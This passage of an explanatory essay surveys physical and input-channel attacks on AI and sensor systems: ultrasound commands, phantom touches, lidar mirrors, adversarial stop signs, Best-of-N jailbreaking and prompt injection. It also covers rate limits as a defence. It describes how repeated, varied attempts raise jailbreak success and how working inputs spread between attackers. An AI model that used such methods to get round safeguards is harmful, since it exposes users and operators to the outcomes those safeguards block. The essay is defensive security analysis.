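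Filters placed before the amplifier can reduce the effect of ultrasound, but they are hard to add to existing products. *MetaGuardian* (2025) explains that built-in microphones usually sit inside closed chips that are hard to modify, and that circuits vary too much between devices for one design to suit them all. Xiao and colleagues report that ultrasound attacks have since reached about 20 metres, and that the distortion these attacks rely on is common in microphones and impossible to eliminate.

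Software can look for signs of an attack instead. A detector called EarArray recognises ultrasound by using the fact that high frequencies fade faster than low ones as they travel through air. It detected inaudible commands with 99.0% accuracy, according to *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). EarArray was a research prototype, and this result is only weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who adapt to it.

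### False touches and phantom obstacles

A touchscreen detects a finger by the way it disturbs an electric field. In *Invisible Finger*, Shan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) produced the same disturbance with equipment hidden under a table. A phone or tablet lying face down on the table registered touches that nobody had made, including taps, long presses and swipes.

In tests on eight devices, the share of attempts that produced a false touch ranged from 57% on an iPhone SE to 100% on an iPad Pro and three Android phones. But an attacker also needs the touch to land in the right place. Most touches on the iPad landed within about a pixel of each other, while those on the Android phones scattered widely in one direction, which would have made it much harder to press a particular button.

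The attack's success also depended on the table's material and thickness. It worked on the iPad 100% of the time through 10 millimetres of acrylic, 76% through 15 and 40% through 20. Shan and colleagues say that common tabletops are about 13 or 16 millimetres thick. At 10 millimetres the attack also worked through wood and marble, but a copper sheet stopped it.

A metal plate behind the kiosk's screen might therefore block this route, although the researchers didn't test one there. Xiao and colleagues find that attacks using radio or electric fields generally have a short range and often need bulky, expensive equipment. These attacks are a greater risk on a café table that an attacker can prepare in advance than at a busy counter.

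An attacker who managed to inject touches into the twenty-button kiosk could only place one of its 8,420 possible orders. The same attack on a phone could do far more harm, because a few touches in the right places can install an app or connect another device.

Some systems can cause serious harm with one wrong answer. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light, and a self-driving car uses it to decide whether the road ahead is clear. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can make a lidar register an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. In tests with Autoware, a widely used open driving system, mirrors disrupted object detection and led to hazardous driving.

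A mirror sends the lidar's own pulses along a misleading path before they return, so a check for pulses from another source would find nothing wrong. Laser attacks have also kept up with improvements in the sensors. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a way to hide objects from newer lidars without the precise timing that earlier methods needed.

### When a narrow sensor helps the attacker

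The interfaces above accept few commands, but their sensors record a rich signal. Replacing the sensor with one that records less may not solve the problem, because it gives the defender less evidence as well as giving an attacker fewer measurements to alter.

Many fingerprint readers on phones are too small to capture a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a new print if it matches any of them. *DeepMasterPrints* (2017) explains that if a user registers n fingers and the phone keeps k partial prints of each, an attacker has n × k chances of a match on every try.

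With three fingers and ten partial prints of each, that is 30 chances. If each comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly matching, a stranger's finger would unlock the phone about 3% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰ ≈ 0.03

An attacker who knows nothing about the owner's finger can improve the odds of a match by choosing which print to present. Aditi Roy, Nasir Memon and Arun Ross introduced the term MasterPrint in 2017 for a partial print that happens to match many people. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) counts a print as a MasterPrint if it matches more than 4% of the users in a database.

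A whole fingerprint contains more detail than a partial one, so a false match is less likely. *PrintListener* (2024) tested both using artificial prints designed to match many people with the same general pattern, such as a loop or a whorl. The attacks succeeded significantly more often on partial prints, which the paper attributes to the information missing from them.

The attack also worked on what appear to have been complete prints, matching about half of users within five attempts when the system was set to accept 0.1% of wrong fingers. Five randomly chosen fingers should match only about 0.5% of users at that setting. A false acceptance rate measured with ordinary fingers is therefore a poor guide to how well a reader will resist prints designed for an attack.

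Yan and colleagues note that a stronger filter can block some attacks, but if an attack takes effect before the signal reaches the filter, the filter may also remove the high-frequency traces that would have revealed it. With DolphinAttack, the recording being checked would contain the false voice but not the ultrasound that carried it.

The same reasoning applies to a bank that tries to detect synthetic voices on phone calls. The phone line discards part of the sound, and any signs of synthesis in that part never reach the detector. The line also removes some of the fine changes an attacker might make to a recording, so whether it helps the bank or the attacker depends on whether the evidence or the attack survives better. The bank would have to test its detector on real calls, since a good result on studio recordings could be misleading.

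Collecting more input is sometimes a better defence than restricting it. The face check that included the area around the face detected the edges of a printed photograph. Xie suggests combining the armband's muscle signals with its motion sensors, because a radio signal that imitates a clenched fist doesn't move the arm.

Adding sensors makes an attack harder only if the attacker can't fool them all at once. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors can't fully protect a system, and neither can constant feedback or more intelligent processing of the signal.

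A designer can limit the input to one part of a system and give another part the full signal. A kiosk, for example, can pass a single command to the part that places orders and send the complete sensor signal to a separate program that checks for tampering. This keeps the command list short without discarding evidence, but the checking program is another recogniser with a rich input, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

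## When a physical limit was said to protect a system, how long did it hold?

An attacker who can't edit a system's data files has to go through its sensors, and cameras and microphones lose or distort part of what reaches them. Researchers have suggested several times that this loss and distortion would stop adversarial examples, and others have tried to prove them wrong. The dates of these exchanges give a rough idea of how long such a limit protects a system.

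### Altered pictures in front of a camera

Early research on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could give the model an image file. Nobody knew whether the alterations would survive printing and a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put this to the test in July 2016. They used full access to Inception v3, a standard image classifier, to alter pictures slightly. They then printed the pictures, photographed the pages with a phone and calculated how many of the attacks stopped working:

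destruction rate = (altered pictures the model got right once photographed) / (altered pictures that had fooled it as files)

Photographing the pictures destroyed only 12.5% of the attacks made with the crudest method and the largest alterations, but 72% to 90% of those made with the most refined method. The attacks that worked most convincingly as files were often the most fragile. When Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the model misclassified with high confidence, photographing them destroyed 88% to 93% of the refined method's attacks. They suggest that this method's alterations depended on fine details that printing and photography wiped out.

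The researchers tested under mild conditions, in normal indoor light with the phone pointed almost straight at the page, and software cropped and straightened each picture before the model received it. But they made no effort to help the alterations survive, so a determined attacker could expect to do better.

### A claim about moving cars

A year later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that movement would protect self-driving cars. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances and angles. Even if an altered sign fools the car in a few frames, the car can go by what it sees in most frames.

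The researchers tested this with YOLO, a detector that both locates and names objects in a scene. With their most effective alteration, YOLO found altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones from half a metre, but 96% as often from a metre and a half. They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO rarely misidentified the altered signs, though it mistook one for a sports ball in two frames.

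The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered prints from the longer distance, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection. One alteration, made for a different model, worked better from further away. Most importantly, none of the attacks was adaptive, meaning designed to work from many distances. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that whether such an attack could be made was an open question. If it couldn't, they wrote, there was a good prospect that adversarial examples would become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

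The first response came the following week, on 17 July 2017, when OpenAI published Athalye's *Robust adversarial inputs*, which presented pictures that kept fooling a classifier as their size and angle changed. The method searches for one alteration that works on average across many simulated views rather than just one.

These examples were image files. Solid objects followed on 31 October, in labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes two of them, a 3D-printed turtle and a baseball, each photographed 100 times from different viewpoints. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

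### What Lu and colleagues had right

Athalye conceded that ordinary adversarial examples stop working when the view changes, and gave an example in which enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the right answer. An alteration also generally had to be larger to work across more varied views.

The turtle didn't settle the question about cars either, because it fooled a classifier rather than a detector and was photographed from a roughly fixed distance. Another group had fooled a classifier with altered stop signs, but had first cropped each photograph to the sign. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave the full pictures and videos to two standard detectors, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). A detector has to locate the sign itself, and does so imprecisely,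 so an alteration must also work when the sign is off-centre. Lu and colleagues now claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Three of the same researchers overturned that claim within two months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) printed three altered stop signs and filmed them from a passing car. The detector found the two milder versions about as often as a real sign nearby. It found the most heavily altered one in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for the real sign. Even this version often failed to fool the detector at close range, where a car most needs to detect the sign.

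Other attacks soon worked better. In April 2018, *ShapeShifter* (2018) described signs that fooled a standard detector, though a person would probably notice the changes. That July, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported stickers that made detectors miss a stop sign, and others that made them detect one that wasn't there. Its experiments also confirmed that the alterations used earlier against classifiers were not enough to fool detectors. A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car system in real driving conditions, without access to its internals.

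### From sound files to rooms

In January 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, transcribed them as any sentence the researchers chose. People could barely hear the difference. The attack worked when DeepSpeech was given the audio files directly but failed when the recordings were played aloud, because the loudspeaker, room and microphone all change the waveform.

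This hindered subtle alterations to speech, but not hostile sound in general. Devices had already acted on sounds that people couldn't understand, and attacks using ultrasound or lasers didn't rely on faint changes to ordinary speech.

The obstacle didn't last long. The same month, Xuejing Yuan and colleagues reported that commands hidden in songs worked over the air against another recogniser, Kaldi. In October 2018, Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma successfully attacked DeepSpeech over the air. They simulated echoes and noise while searching for the alteration, much as Athalye had simulated different views. They had full access to the model and used short phrases, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could make any device in any room transcribe a long sentence.

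Attackers can prepare all these recordings in advance. Interfering with live speech is harder, because the attacker has to act before hearing the words they want to disrupt. In 2022, Mia Chiquier and colleagues described a way to do this by predicting the sound of upcoming speech, and reported that it worked in real rooms. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, June 2026) added a language model that predicts the words.

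They measured the word error rate, which compares wrong, missing and extra words with the number of words spoken. Their new attack raised it from 2% to 35.6% on Wav2Vec 2.0, a widely used speech model. Their version of the 2022 method reached 12.2% under the same conditions. They calculated these figures assuming that the attacker's computer responded instantly, but generating the interference took 0.6 seconds on average. When they allowed for a delay of half a second or a second, the new attack produced error rates of 11% to 21%.

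It isn't clear that predicting the right words is what helps the attack. When Xie and colleagues replaced the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the upcoming speech, the attack usually became weaker. They tested only on recordings and left tests over the air to future work. The attack also had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, which works differently from Wav2Vec 2.0. Where it succeeds, it garbles the transcript but doesn't let the attacker choose the words, so at a speech-only kiosk it might spoil other customers' orders but couldn't reliably place a particular one.

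### How to read the dates

The table gives the time between each claim, or first reported failure, and a published result against it.

| Limit | Starting point | Result against it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing views, for image files | July 2017 | Athalye, July 2017 | About a week |
| Changing views, for solid objects | July 2017 | labsix, October 2017 | Three and a half months |
| Detectors instead of classifiers | October 2017 | Lu and colleagues, December 2017 | Two months |
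| Changing views, for a commercial car | July 2017 | *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, July 2019 | Two years |
| Playing sound in a room, for DeepSpeech | January 2018 | Yakura and Sakuma, October 2018 | Nine months |

The same claim appears to have lasted either one week or two years, depending on what counts as breaking it. The longer times also depend on how many people were trying to break the claim. A confident claim about self-driving cars attracts challengers, while a limit on an obscure sensor may stand for years because nobody has tested it.

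Changes in viewing distance, viewing angle and room echo stopped protecting systems soon after attackers began to account for them. These effects follow well-understood physics, so an attacker can simulate thousands of variations on a computer and look for an alteration that works in most of them. Distortion that an attacker can simulate protects a system less than does a component that the attacker can't copy or observe.

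### Commercial cars and the signs they remember

The 2019 success against one car did not lead to a general method. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three attacks published in 2018, 2019 and 2022 on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each attack uses stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed limit sign from the car. They prepared the stickers using two open models because the cars' own software is secret.

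Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and open model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of one car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other research models. The 2022 attack had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars in this test.

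Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. Three of the cars remembered a sign after a single second in view, and kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If h₁ to hₘ are the chances of hiding the sign in each of m stretches of road, the chance of hiding it altogether is

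h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to report a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. If a₁ to aₘ are the chances of success in each stretch, the overall chance is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it would hide a real sign only 3% of the time but make the car report a false one 97% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because the formulas treat the stretches as independent, and neighbouring views of the same sticker are not.

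The researchers also applied the formulas to measurements on research models. With full access, the three attacks hid a stop sign in 48% to 87% of frames on average. The estimated chance of hiding it from a car with memory was 5% for one attack, 7% for another and 45% for the third. For false signs, one method had an estimated success rate of 88% with full access and 64% on models it wasn't made for. The researchers did not test false signs on the four cars, so the low success rate on those cars is not evidence about false-sign attacks, which memory makes easier.

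Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the two successful attacks were against a car that had it. Differences between the cars' software and the open models may matter more.

The researchers tested the cars at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park in sunny weather. By their formula, driving slowly gives a car more chances to recognise a sign, so the attacks might do better at normal speeds. The researchers also had to recreate all three attacks because none of the original teams had released their code, and the attacks were not designed to defeat memory. The result is good evidence that the published attacks don't work on most cars as they stand, but weaker evidence that an attacker who bought the same car and practised on it would fail.

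### When inputs have to obey rules

In some fields, an altered input has to make sense as well as fool the model. Programs that detect network intruders examine traffic records, in which some combinations of values are impossible. For example, certain markers exist only in traffic that uses TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, so a system can discard a record that has these markers but lists a different protocol. Researchers call such rules domain constraints. In image files, by contrast, an attacker can usually change any pixel independently of the others.

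In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) measured how much these rules help. They used a program to learn the rules from data on network traffic and phishing websites, then created adversarial examples with full access to the models. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke the rules. The researchers tried to repair these by changing more values, and counted any that still broke the rules as failed attacks. In one experiment, enforcing the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. The researchers chose the most permissive set of rules their method could learn, so stricter rules might have stopped more attacks.

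An earlier study, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that the constrained systems it examined were as vulnerable as unconstrained ones. Its attacks, which follow the rules from the start, caused misclassification more than 95% of the time. Even when the attacker could control only five randomly chosen values, about half the attacks succeeded.

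Both results can be true if the rules block most ready-made attacks but leave enough valid inputs for an attacker to find one that works by searching. The repaired Go programs had the same problem, since every move that beat them was legal. The highest figures in both studies are not reliable estimates for a modern system, because they come from particular experiments and the 2021 study's network data derives from a collection made in 1999.

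Unlike the protection from a blurry camera, the protection from a rule doesn't depend on what attackers are able to do, because the system checks records against the rule and better equipment won't make an impossible record valid. But rules that a program learns from examples can be wrong. They may be loose enough to let impossible records through, or so strict that they reject genuine records that don't resemble the examples.

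### What the published record leaves out

The cases above are not a fair sample of all physical limits. An attack that breaks a well-known claim is easier to publish than one that fails, because a failure may only mean the researchers didn't try hard enough. A company whose product resists attacks for ten years also has little reason to write about it.

Suppose designers rely on 100 physical limits and attackers break 20 of them within a year. If researchers publish all 20 successful attacks but only 2 tests of the limits that held, a reader will find 22 cases and conclude that 91% of limits fail, when the true figure is 20%. The average time to failure is also misleading, because it leaves out limits that haven't failed yet, such as one that has held for six years.

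Attack papers can also make each success look more general than it is. Wang and colleagues list six earlier studies of physical attacks on signs. Only two of them tested attacks on a commercial car, and each used just one car model. The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% appeared only when researchers tested several attacks on several cars.

The tests described here also differ from real attacks, because researchers chose the place, the weather and the target, and nobody was trying to profit or avoid arrest. A lack of reported incidents may mean that criminals have easier options, such as knocking over a stop sign, rather than that the camera protects the car.

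Incidents could also go unreported. Detectors miss some ordinary signs, so an investigator might mistake a successful attack for a normal error. Companies may prefer not to disclose weaknesses. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which cars they had tested, so drivers can't tell which one missed the stop sign.

It is safest to assume that a car will fail to recognise some signs, whether or not anyone attacks them. Gilmer and colleagues note that signs blow over in the wind, some junctions that need a sign never had one, and pedestrians sometimes wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that handles these cases safely will also limit the harm from an altered sign, however long the camera's protection lasts.

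## Do slow channels and limits on attempts stop an attacker?

An input channel that can't block an attack may still slow it down. A customer who has to say every order aloud can make far fewer attempts in an hour than a program that sends text. Most attempts fail, but an attacker needs only one to succeed, so the number of attempts matters.

As in the earlier examples of repeated tries, if each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

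1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. The number of attempts can therefore matter more than how much an attacker can put into each one. Suppose attacks on a text box work 5% of the time, but the system blocks a user after three attempts. Attacks on a speech kiosk work only 1% of the time, but the kiosk has no limit on attempts. The attacker's chance of success is 14% at the text box and, after 100 orders, 63% at the kiosk.

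Real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts, where the formula predicts 38%, and to 63% with 100 attempts, where it predicts 99%.

This estimate is too high because p differs between requests. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker succeeds on 43% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every request had a 1% chance. More attempts can't raise that above 50%.

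### Thousands of tries by text, image and sound

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) measured how well repeated attempts worked against the models of that year. The researchers sent each of 159 harmful requests many times, randomly changing its form but not what it asked for. They sent the requests as text, as pictures of the written request, and as sound, using software to vary a human recording of each one. A language model judged the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. Even a partly useful answer counted as a success.

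Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when the researchers asked once in plain text. When they varied the text over repeated attempts, it complied with 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The table gives the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Sound, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
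| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Image attacks consistently succeeded less often than text attacks, although an image can carry thousands of times as many bits as a sentence. After 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, text attacks had succeeded on 87% of requests and image attacks on 56%. Text attacks had reached 50% after 100 attempts, and a smooth curve between the two text results reaches 56% at about 160. On that estimate, an attacker limited to images needed about 45 times as many attempts to reach the same success rate, but the limit didn't stop the attack.

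Attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded more often through sound than through text, by 10 percentage points at the same number of attempts. But each channel had its own kind of random variation, so the gaps between channels may reflect the variations as much as the channels themselves.

### The shape of the curve

Hughes and colleagues found that most of their results fit a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

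ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, written as a fraction, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side is zero when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The constant a is the left side's value at one attempt. The constant b, or slope, sets how quickly extra attempts raise the success rate.

A curve through the two results for varied text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. On this curve, the success rate is 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000.

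A power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower curve to averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Three imaginary requests are enough to show the effect.

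| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average | 25% | 58% | 88% |

Once an attacker has made enough attempts at a given request, the chance of having succeeded on it rises quickly, but the average success rate across requests rises slowly because harder requests remain. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with slope b requires the density of requests with a very small chance p of success per attempt to be proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. A smaller b means that the attack is very unlikely to succeed on more of the requests. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the law because the attack succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no group of very hard ones.

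### Does the channel change the slope?

If a channel makes every request ten times less likely to succeed on each try, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same result. That changes a but not the slope, b. To change the slope, a channel has to make some requests much harder than others. If it makes some impossible, the success rate levels off below 100% however long the attacker continues.

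Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models while a varied widely, but they didn't isolate the channel's effect on either. Their clearest evidence of a change in slope is that success rose much more slowly when they repeated each request in exactly the same form. After 500 audio attempts, varied recordings had succeeded on three times as many requests as identical ones with GPT-4o, and 4.75 times as many with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A transcription step that turned all the varied recordings into the same text might therefore flatten the curve, leaving the attacker to rely on the randomness in the model's answers.

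Forecasts also depend on the slope. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random variation was weaker than a rival attack on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth. A test that gave each attack one try would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for an attacker willing to make many attempts.

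Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the slope is constant. In Biroli's model of the process, tested on five open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the slope grows gradually with each attempt. If so, a forecast with a fixed slope would underestimate a persistent attacker's success, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models that were easiest to break. However, most of Biroli's tests added noise to the models' internal numbers, which no ordinary input channel allows.

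### Newer models

Simple disguises have become much less effective. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful text requests on Anthropic's models and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Franco didn't test thousands of random variations of each request, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024.

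Attacks succeeded more often when another language model read the target's answers and rewrote refused requests accordingly. These attacks worked on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Successes usually came within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. A round can include several messages, but a limit of a hundred messages a day would probably stop few of these attacks. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback worked on 7.6% of requests, and limits on repeated attempts cannot stop these attacks because they need only one attempt.

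Repeating a prompt injection can still make it much more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts. The two settings differ in more than their input channels, so we can't attribute the gap to the channel alone. The attack might also work occasionally in the coding environment, since an attack with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would fail 200 times in a row about one time in twenty.

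Later models may do better. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But none of these tests compares text, images and sound over thousands of attempts on a 2026 model, and the 2026 comparison of spoken attacks stopped at 20 attempts.

### Turning attempts into time

Each spoken attempt takes time because people speak slowly. The table assumes ten seconds per request and excludes the model's response time. The last two columns show what a deliberate limit would add.

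| Attempts | Spoken without a break | One a minute | Twenty a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 minutes | 1.7 hours | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 hours | 50 days |
| 7,200 | 20 hours | 5 days | 360 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 days | 500 days |

An attacker could more easily spend seventeen minutes with a voice assistant at home than hold up a drive-through for that long. Twenty hours would put off most people, but ten friends could do two hours each. However, nobody can reproduce by mouth all the changes Hughes and colleagues made with software, so a speaker might need more attempts than they did.

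A better attack also needs fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues put a prepared opening before each spoken request, they matched their earlier success on two Gemini models with 222 times fewer attempts on average. That would cut 7,200 attempts to about 32, and 20 hours to just over five minutes, although the opening makes each request longer.

With synthetic speech, an attacker can generate thousands of varied recordings and play them all night without having to speak, but a microphone still receives them one after another. At ten seconds each, it can take at most 8,640 a day. That limit disappears if the attacker can upload sound files, and it weakens if the system accepts many calls at once. For example, 7,200 ten-second requests would take 12 minutes over 100 phone lines.

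### Putting the delay back

A designer can restore the delay with a rate limit, which caps how often someone can use the model. *Input threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends limits for each user as well as an overall cap. It says rate limits slow attacks rather than prevent them, and gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions, which takes about seven days at one a minute.

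A limit for each user works only if the system can tell users apart. If each account gets 20 attempts a day, an attacker with 500 accounts can make 10,000 attempts a day. OWASP suggests making accounts harder to create, for example by checking identity or setting puzzles that programs can't easily solve. A cap on total attempts across all accounts also limits attackers with many accounts, but an attacker who uses it up shuts out everyone else.

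A limit on attempts protects much less if it resets. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker blocked permanently after 20 attempts has a 2% chance of succeeding, while one who gets 20 attempts every day will almost certainly succeed within a year. A bank can lock a card after three wrong codes because it knows which codes are wrong, but a model's refusal is weaker evidence of an attack. The ten audio models in the earlier comparison refused 17% of harmless requests, so an honest user who made 20 requests like those would get about three refusals.

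The system could instead look for repeated attempts. OWASP recommends checking each user's series of inputs for patterns that no single input would reveal. Hughes and colleagues' method should be fairly easy to spot, because it asks for the same thing thousands of times. A detector that compares the meaning of requests could catch the repetition even if every version looks or sounds different. An attacker could respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts or mixing them with ordinary questions.

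Requiring proof that a person is present would stop a program from playing recordings all night, but only if the check worked better than the ones attackers fooled using loudspeakers with plastic pipes. Even a perfect check would only restore the 20 hours. It wouldn't show that the person was honest, or that they hadn't already tried a thousand times under other names.

### Using the time

An attack that takes a week gives the operator a week to notice it, block the account and repair the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives one example of how quickly a developer can make such a repair. On 30 October, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, told OpenAI that an unreleased version of the model rarely refused requests in one test when its separate filters were switched off. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused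 every request in that test even without the filters, and released the model on 17 November.

OWASP's example attack would also take seven days. But SecureBio told OpenAI exactly what it had found, which an attacker would not do. A defender can start repairs only after noticing a problem, so a rate limit without monitoring may not help at all.

Time can also help an attacker, who can fail against one version of a model and try again after the next update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and then adjusted when its new models refuse risky requests. In Franco's tests, the newest of the three models was the least robust to the two kinds of attack that all three faced, though Franco used a newer attacking model against it.

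### When someone shares a working input

Delay protects a system only while each attacker has to search for a working input. If one person spends 20 hours finding one and passes it to 1,000 others, that works out to 72 seconds of searching per user.

The successful inputs in Hughes and colleagues' study did not work reliably. When the researchers sent them again, the models gave harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for sound. Such an input would still greatly help someone who received it. At 15%, that person would need about seven tries on average, or just over a minute of ten-second recordings, though the rates varied between inputs and some would take much longer.

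An attacker can also search for a working input on a similar model, since that input may work on the target system too. OWASP notes that some prompt injections use standard text known to expose weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues found that the same requests tended to be hardest to jailbreak across models. An attacker can therefore use a model without limits on attempts to learn which requests are worth trying on one that has them. If every kiosk in a restaurant chain runs the same model, an input found at one may work at all of them.

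Sharing a method can also warn the defender, unless it circulates only in a private group. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak, but the claim still gave the company something to examine.

If a sentence that gets free milkshakes from the kiosk spreads among customers, each may need to say it only once or twice, so a limit of two orders per customer would hardly affect them. The restaurant's losses would depend on how soon someone noticed the missing payments and changed the system.

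## Which input restrictions rule out a whole kind of attack?

Some restrictions limit the form of an input, such as removing the keyboard, transcribing speech before it reaches the system, masking the writing in a picture or blocking unreadable text. Most restrictions of this kind still let an attacker make a request in an ordinary sentence.

Designers can limit which instructions can reach the part of the system that takes actions. Suppose one program in an ordering kiosk turns everything a customer says into item numbers and quantities, and the program that places orders accepts nothing else. A customer may be able to make the first program do almost anything, but no wording, including one nobody has thought of yet, can produce a refund, because none of the values that program can send stands for one.

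### How databases became safer

Web developers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, for decades. A website that looks up a customer's order puts the customer's name into a command written in SQL, a language for controlling databases. If the program just joins the name to the command, an attacker can enter text that the database treats as part of the command, and use it to read or change other people's records.

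Some developers tried to block the characters that these attacks use, but the filters often failed because attackers found other ways to write the same command. The filters also rejected genuine names with apostrophes. Limits on permitted characters have failed elsewhere too. *English Shellcode* (2009) showed that attackers could disguise harmful machine code as English text.

Parameterised queries worked much better. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command. Customers can still enter any characters.

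Nothing inside a language model enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions and outside material. The model receives both as one series of tokens and predicts the next token, as David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C also warns against blocking known attack phrases, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

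*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about messages between apps. A program can easily block a particular type of message, but rules about the content of free text are much harder to enforce. The paper cites an experiment in which no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple".

Adding a language model to an application can bring back SQL injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe applications in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database command. An attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because the model writes the harmful command and the application runs it.

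### One model reads and another acts

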